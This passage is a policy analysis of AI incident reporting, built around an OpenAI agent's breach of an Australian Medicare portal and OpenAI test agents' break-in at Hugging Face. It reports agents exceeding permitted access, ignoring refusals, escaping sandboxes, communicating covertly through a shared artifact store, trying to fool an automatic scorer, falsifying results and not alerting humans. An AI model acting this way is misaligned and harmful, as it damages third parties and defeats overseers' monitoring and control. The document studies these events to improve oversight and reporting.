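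A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the drug caused the harm. Experts then examine whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and what else could explain it. If the suspicion remains, researchers can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

Governments could apply the same test to AI by comparing the share of reports about one chatbot that mention self-harm with the share for other chatbots. They would not need to know how many people use each. They would have to allow for publicity, since a single lawsuit can prompt journalists to look for similar cases. They would also need databases that consistently record the product and its version, and a shared vocabulary of harms like the standard medical vocabulary that drug regulators have. AI databases differ even in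 whether they count a near miss as an incident.

Other parts of drug monitoring are harder to copy. Doctors usually know which medicine a patient took, but a loan applicant may not know that AI was involved. Developers can also change a chatbot overnight, whereas a tablet's ingredients stay the same. Regulators can use prescriptions and sales to estimate how many people take a drug, but developers publish little about how people use their models. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used official records of miles driven to measure the use of self-driving cars in California. For deepfakes, it had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, which is a poor guide to how many fakes people make.

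Investigators can give a stored AI model the same conversation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. In this respect AI is easier to investigate than medicine, where it would be unethical to keep giving a patient a suspect drug. But investigators need the model's original version and the records, and usually only the companies have them.

### What pooled records can reveal

Drug regulators share reports internationally because a rare reaction may appear only once or twice in each country. Failures in AI testing can be scattered in the same way. Anthropic was able to trace four break-ins by AI models to tests built by one partner because all the models were its own. If the four cases had been spread across four developers, each developer might have blamed its own mistake. Finding the common source would have required all four reports, each naming the partner.

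The databases do not yet record such details consistently. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added an incident in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and had impersonated its staff. Epoch AI named the testing company but not the models or their developers, because it had not independently verified which models were involved. This was fair to the developers, but analysts can link the case only to others involving the same tester, not to others involving the same model. The OECD's entry on Hugging Face names the developer but does not identify who built or ran the test.

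Even with complete records of accidents, governments could not tell which companies are less careful without knowing how many tests each had run. A company that runs half of the industry's tests will probably appear in about half of the accidents, even if it is as careful as its competitors.

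## Reporting incidents to governments and across borders

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI copied non-public files from an Australian government website. No journalist noticed, so nobody could have learned of it from a database compiled from the news. The government found out almost three months later, when OpenAI emailed a public inbox, which no law clearly required the company to do.

### Eighty-three days

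IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The company had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was an experimental model for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with data on Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anybody's medical records.

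The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, so accounts that give either date are correct. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. A count of 84 days combines the Californian date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

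OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing the activity of its models in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). It had started the review after the Hugging Face attack in July. The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to report it.

A legal deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident could have cut most of the 29-day delay in reporting, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. To shorten that earlier delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48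 hours.

The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address for the public to report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email about 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. An adviser to the responsible minister had to ask whether anyone had contacted the institute.

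The first report was also partly wrong. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. In its public statement ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Officials had similar trouble with three other websites that OpenAI's agents had visited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described these visits as "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian health authorities, and that it was unclear how much of the information in it should have been accessible. A first notice will often contain mistakes like these, so a reporting duty also needs to cover corrections.

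### Who would have had to be told

Several laws now require developers to report AI incidents. They differ in almost everything a government would want to know.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Confidentiality | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Authorities must protect trade secrets | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
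| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider to the authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities must protect trade secrets | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests | January 2026 |
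| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Similar to California's | January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Cyber incident above a set level of damage | Operator of the affected network to the authorities | Usually 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Officials must protect trade secrets | November 2025 |

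The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering the Australian case. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI has signed all of it. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. If the code covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to inform the AI Office by 16 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. Signatories must also update their report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, which would have given OpenAI a chance to correct the statement about credentials.

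The breach probably did not count as a serious incident under the Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental rights, and the agent took aggregate statistics from an old portal. The model was also unreleased, and the server was outside the EU. The developer is the first to judge each of these points.

Article 73 would not have applied, because it requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems, and a research agent under test is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The EU's 2026 amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this reporting duty, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

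California's law applies to OpenAI directly, but its threshold is high. A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage
- a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

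The Medicare agent injured nobody and, as far as is known, got past Australia's controls without deceiving OpenAI. If the incident had crossed the reporting threshold, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 26 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 14 August, but the state's law was not yet in force and has a similar threshold.

The Chinese measures require the organisation whose network is affected to report the incident. If the portal had been in China, its operator would have had to report the breach within hours of finding it. This requirement works well for attacks that the victim notices, but Services Australia did not know about the breach.

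A report under any of these laws would also have gone to a government other than Australia's. The AI Act allows but does not require European authorities to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with them. California's law lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. A report could therefore have met every deadline in the table without reaching the Australian government.

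### Incidents with several causes

Reporting rules also have to define what counts as one incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. It cites fuel prices in Germany, which rose when sellers' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, without any agreement to raise them. Each seller could truthfully say that its own software had worked as intended, so the authority would receive no incident report.

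In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-linked attackers had divided a cyberattack into small, harmless-looking tasks for its model Claude that did not reveal their full purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that such an attack, too, would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because no single event caused the harm. They also criticise the lack of a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents themselves.

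The Act is broader than that reading of the draft. It covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so a provider whose software was one cause among several may still have to report. But a provider can report only the indirect effects it can see, and a petrol station's software supplier does not see its competitors' algorithms. Letting outsiders report incidents would help more here than widening the definition, because a motorists' association or a competition authority can see all the prices at once.

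The guidance could also ask providers to name any other AI systems involved, even if they are unsure what part those systems played. An authority that received several such reports could then combine them.

### A common form

Reports are easier to compare if everyone answers the same questions, so the OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria in eight groups. Governments may adopt it as a template, but it creates no duty to report. The table outlines each group and shows how an official might fill in a short version for the Australian case.

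| Group | What it asks for | Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date, place, sources, organisations involved | OpenAI agent retrieves non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, Australia, 19 June 2026 |
| Harm details | Type and severity of harm, with figures if available | Unauthorised access to a government server; no known loss of personal data; rated low by the agency |
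| People and planet | Who was affected, and which of the OECD's AI principles are at stake | Services Australia and users of the portal; security and accountability |
| Economic context | Industry, business function, any critical infrastructure | Public administration and health; training and evaluation of a model |
| Data and input | Data behind the system and what it received | Question about spending on skin medicines; web pages; training data unknown |
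| AI model | Type of model and its characteristics | Experimental internal language model with reduced safeguards; version unknown |
| Task and output | What the system was doing, how independently, and with what result | Web research as an autonomous agent; ran commands, retrieved and wrote files |
| Other information | Anything else that helps to understand the event | Discovered 11 August, reported 10 September, portal offline 15 September |

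A health ministry elsewhere could learn from this form that research agents may attack statistics portals, and could check its own portal, but it could not search its server records for the same model because the form does not include the model's version.

The dates of discovery and notification appear only under "Other information", although they matter most for judging how the developer and the government responded. A country that adopted the form for mandatory reports should give these dates their own fields. It should also ask how many similar runs ended without incident. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, but many may never have connected to the internet, so dividing the known breaches by this total would give a meaninglessly small rate.

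Two careful officials could also disagree about severity. One might count the copied files and the portal's closure as harm and record an incident. Another might record a hazard because the data were aggregate and the portal was old. A shared form makes such a disagreement visible, but the countries still have to settle it.

### When the company decides

When companies have no legal duty to report incidents, governments depend on what those companies choose to disclose. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

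Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company.

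The most serious incidents therefore have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach would probably have gone there too, since it affected a foreign government. If the breach had counted as a minor case, with the 12 business days running from its discovery, the deadline would have been 27 August.

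A public report on that date could have done harm, because the portal was still online and still had the flaw. The owner of a system needs to be warned first, in private, and then the authorities that can help protect similar systems. The public can usually wait until the flaw is fixed. A company's promise to publish quickly therefore cannot replace a duty to warn the victim at once.

The scheme is broader than the laws in one respect. OpenAI will disclose cases even if they harmed nobody and are not part of a pattern, The Standard reported. One of the first six reports described a model that created a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. No law in the table would have required OpenAI to report this, but other developers can use the report to check whether their own models do the same. OpenAI warned readers not to infer from such cases how often misalignment occurs.

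A company also decides how to classify an event. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers a separate episode that OpenAI had treated as an example of misalignment, much like a research finding. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. It said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU's code of practice. Both are partly right, because the code sets deadlines for serious incidents but many cases of misalignment fall below its threshold.

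On 18 September, after reading about the six reports, a member of the Australian minister's staff asked whether the Medicare breach fell into one of OpenAI's categories and whether the company would announce it. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia replied that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government itself announced the breach on 24 September. A government that first hears of an incident from the company responsible may want to control the news, so public disclosure by companies can be useful to citizens even when officials already know about the incident.

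OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported cases months after they happened.

### Australia's plans for a duty to report

Australia's government ordered a rapid review of its reporting arrangements. The *Terms of Reference*, published by the prime minister's department (PM&C) on 24 September, called for recommendations on who should report what, at which threshold and by which route. They also linked the review to Australia's work on common international reporting standards.

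On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting, but the third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), says only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no starting date.

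Companies might stay silent even under a legal duty to report, so the fourth recommendation is to protect developers and others who report incidents and near misses. The protection would be similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. The eighth recommendation is that officials consider criminal law, including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

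Penalties and reporting deadlines can work against each other. An engineer who suspects that a report could become evidence against the company will ask a lawyer before writing it, and the lawyer may take longer than the law allows. The government could protect the report itself but let prosecutors use evidence they obtain independently. Companies should also have to report promptly to receive this protection, so that they cannot wait until a journalist calls and then claim it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, but it is unclear how long they will have.

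OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report.

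The duty will not take effect for some time. In September a minister hoped to introduce AI legislation before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to do so in 2027. A new regulator would enforce the rules and test models independently. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to set out how companies should notify the government.

The Australian government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so other countries can see what Australia intends to change but not exactly which arrangements failed. The emails tabled in parliament are more useful to those countries, but they became public only because a senator asked for them.

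### Channels between governments

Even a government that knows about AI incidents may not tell other governments about them. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, which the newspaper Delo published in Slovenian, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin ask where either government would get the information to send.

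No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for companies to report breaches, but it has no regulatory powers.

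China's government has much more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that several ministries and agencies share responsibility, some of them lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. A Chinese official with the authority to ask about an incident might therefore not know what information to request.

Suppose an agent under test in California damages a hospital's network in Chengdu. For the channel to help, the developer would have to notice the damage and tell the US government, American officials would have to decide to tell the Chinese government, and Chinese officials would have to find the hospital. The channel covers only the step between the two governments. It is still worth having, because in a crisis a message from a known contact could prevent China from mistaking an accident for an American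 attack.

Lee and Hedlin want binding American rules on testing and audits, and clearer responsibilities in China. The next round of talks was due in November. Outsiders will find it hard to judge progress, since the two governments have little reason to publish the messages they exchange.

Seven developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined governments in the declaration that President Macron's office announced in Paris on 9 November (Libnanews, 2026). The developers committed to sharing information about known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. The declaration also calls for independent assessments, better incident reporting and a public directory of non-sensitive results.

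The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. A country that wants to rely on the declaration would need to know what counts as an incident, whom a developer will inform and how soon. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, which could be a chance to settle these questions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to supervising models.

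The declaration followed a similar appeal by Finland and Norway in September for control of frontier models. More than 20 other countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Better reporting therefore has broad political support, but countries outside the EU still have no agreed deadline or form for it.

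### Confidential reports from pilots

Other fields have had to persuade people to report their own failures. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control expected of them on the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

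The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the person who filed a report with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they have learned.

People use the system because they benefit from it. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots also have a personal interest in safer flights.

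With a similar system for AI tests, an engineer who learned that a contractor's supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet could warn competitors through a neutral body. Other customers of the partner whose tests led to Anthropic's four break-ins would have needed such a warning.

Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a few companies train frontier models. If a report said that an agent looking for drug-spending figures had broken into a health portal, many people in the industry could probably guess the developer. The neutral body could share only the general lesson, but other testers might need the details to find the same fault.

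A promise of immunity also gives companies little reason to report where there is no penalty, and OpenAI had no fine to avoid in Australia. A voluntary system for near misses therefore works best alongside a legal duty to report serious incidents, as in aviation, where airlines have to report accidents to investigators. Staff would also need protection from their employers, because confidentiality agreements may forbid them to tell an outsider anything.

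### A scale for nuclear events

Nuclear regulators have the different task of quickly explaining to the public and other countries how bad an event is. Since 1990 they have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident), with 0 for deviations that do not affect safety. Severity increases roughly tenfold with each step.

Officials in the country concerned rate the event by its effects on people and the environment, any loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and the failure of safety measures. The last criterion lets them rate a near miss. If several layers of protection fail and only one remains, an event can reach level 3 even if nobody was exposed to radiation.

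This idea would suit AI. The Medicare breach would rank near the bottom for harm but higher for failed safeguards, because the agent ignored refusals, the test environment gave it access to live government servers, OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for weeks, and the portal was vulnerable. A government would learn from the two ratings that a minor event had exposed a serious weakness.

Countries report on the scale voluntarily. Their legal duty to report comes from a convention that governments adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross a border. Such accidents are also hard to conceal. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident.

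Nobody outside OpenAI could have detected the Medicare breach in the same way. Services Australia held the server records but had no reason to look through them. AI harms also have no common unit like a dose of radiation. Experts often disagreed about severity in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, so a severity scale for AI incidents would need many worked examples before officials in different countries could apply it consistently.

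Early ratings can also be badly wrong. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and a month after the accident raised the rating to 7. The first rating of an AI incident should therefore be dated and marked "provisional". If developers rate their own incidents, someone else should check the ratings, because a lower one would spare the developer bad publicity.

### Notification of disease outbreaks

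The International Health Regulations come closest to a worldwide duty to report. Under these rules of the World Health Organization (WHO), which bind nearly all countries, governments have to notify the WHO of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a notification. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
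- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The rule needs only two positive answers. It lets a government report before it knows the cause and does not require a fixed number of deaths. Under California's law, by contrast, the state would have to wait for injuries in most cases where a developer lost control of a model.

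If these questions were adapted to AI, the Medicare breach would probably have required a notification. Its impact was minor and it was unlikely to restrict trade, but it was unusual, since investigators described it as the first autonomous hack of a government website, and it had already crossed a border. The same model could have tried to enter portals in other countries.

The duty would fall on governments, however, and OpenAI was not legally required to tell the American government about the breach. Health ministries learn of dangerous infections because most countries require doctors and laboratories to report them. An AI treaty modelled on the health rules would fail unless each country placed a similar duty on developers. If only some countries did, companies could move their riskiest tests to the others.

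States do not always report outbreaks they know about. The WHO cannot fine them for failing to report, and reporting can hurt their economies. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government deciding whether to report a dangerous failure in a domestic company's AI model might likewise fear bans on the product and a fall in the company's value.

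The WHO partly overcomes this reluctance by collecting unofficial reports, such as news stories, and asking the government concerned to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give an initial reply. An international body for AI could do the same with press reports and company disclosures. But governments would often be unable to verify these reports unless officials could demand the records from the developer.

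Countries also have to name a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. This is probably the easiest part to copy, because it requires neither a treaty nor agreement on what counts as an incident. Governments could exchange the addresses of offices that are staffed day and night, give them to developers, and test them with a practice message. With this in place, OpenAI's warning would not have waited in an inbox for a day and a half, and the people who read it would have known to call the AI Safety Institute.

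## Investigating one incident: the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The break-in left records on both companies' computers, and several groups of investigators have published what they found. Governments can learn far more from these accounts than from the OECD monitor's short entry on the event, but OpenAI decided much of what outsiders could examine.

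### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, computer environments with little or no internet access. They could download software from a shared internal store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a different task left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so that they were using the store as a message board.

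By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A security alarm went off the next day. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the store to communicate, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop. They discovered the administrator access only after the store broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

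On 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Two days later they found Hugging Face users' credentials openly visible online, and on 11 July they began running their own code on the company's servers. They extended their access until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before either company had connected it with OpenAI's tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while investigating the attack. OpenAI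 (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs 46 days before the break-in, but the company did not recognise its own agents until nine days after it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed signs, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

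The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of source code. They took credentials and some private data. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but it never went into use. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. The agents also misused a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal, which said its own platform was not compromised. On 19 July, agents broke much further into OpenAI's own systems.

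### Who could examine what

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the breach, and OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, both published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood. A ministry that treated the two publications as separate confirmations would count one inquiry twice.

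| Investigator | Evidence | Who set the limits | Outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers and records | Hugging Face | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| OpenAI | Its tests, training runs and internal systems | OpenAI | Hugging Face's records, except what it shared |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | OpenAI, by agreement | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |
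| UN Panel | Published accounts and research | Its UN mandate | Anything the companies kept private |

Hugging Face saw the breach from the victim's side. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as exploring, with some caution, what it could do. Server records are good evidence of what an intruder did and in what order, but much weaker evidence of why. Hugging Face also had its own weaknesses to explain, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company brought in outside forensic specialists.

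OpenAI could see more than any other party, but it was investigating its own conduct. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check important findings, and corrected its public account several times. Dubach considers such corrections normal in an investigation if the company dates and discloses them. Readers still need to compare the versions closely. For example, OpenAI had said that its model Astra was not involved, and its August report adds that a different model from the same family took part in breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

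The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible comes from matching the two companies' records. Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account at another company that the agents had used to store files. It collected these traces before it knew their source, so it could not have copied them from OpenAI.

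### Six days at OpenAI

METR's team visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in all. It took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. For the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection method can make participation look more common than it was, because it is less likely to pick up agents that read the message board and then did something else. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

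To check whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated from this that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied all the records, but an investigator who can check one set against another relies less on the company's word.

About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5 per cent of them. OpenAI removed some details about the size of these experiments from METR's report, so outsiders cannot work out the true share.

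About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model may also have run most of the agents on the test, so these shares do not show that it was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. METR searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to.

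Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motives, because they depend less on the model's interpretation.

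OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. One noted removal concerns how the research model was trained and used. METR stands by its conclusions, though it admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows the pressure on an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited again.

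The review covered seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI requested one of them, whether the test itself had contributed. METR was not asked whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The scope also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs, as well as the first message boards in May and the events of 19 July.

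### Conflicting findings

The reports disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's report describes them as trying to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. When METR had an AI agent classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most apparently had both aims. METR did not have time to check the classification. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that was looking for the scorer.

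The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the secret text they were supposed to obtain by hacking. In their messages, they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained any other way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the answer, so they could have passed by submitting the text.

METR and OpenAI also differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts it received from OpenAI, though the cases it noticed were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if they concern different records, so a government relying on such logs would need to know which records each statement covers.

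### The UN Panel's brief

The UN Panel's thematic brief appeared less than four weeks after the two August reports. As of 30 September, the latest version was still the unedited one dated 21 September. The brief relies on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research.

The UN Panel's summary of the brief lists as observed that, between May and July, agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, "cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it", and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. Most of this is well supported, but the claim about cheating needs qualifying. METR found that by 13 July the agents had no general way to fool the ExploitGym scorer, and that they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. They were mainly trying to deceive software. However, OpenAI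 describes agents that cheated successfully in earlier training.

The brief also draws an inference about training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful attempts, which makes the behaviour behind those attempts more likely. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, and reward tampering occurs when it interferes with the process that gives the reward. In an example OpenAI gives from its own training, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it.

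OpenAI then reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. Agents had probed off-limits systems more often as the run went on. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but the more serious kind increased sharply. This fits the UN Panel's inference. However, OpenAI carried out the review itself, and METR's remit did not cover it. The model was probably also becoming more capable during training, which could explain part of the increase. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could repeat the training without rewarding such behaviour and compare the results.

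The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, says that current training methods "can" lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The evidence supports the claim that this can happen, but does not show how often it does.

The brief uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might occur, and it does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. It also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

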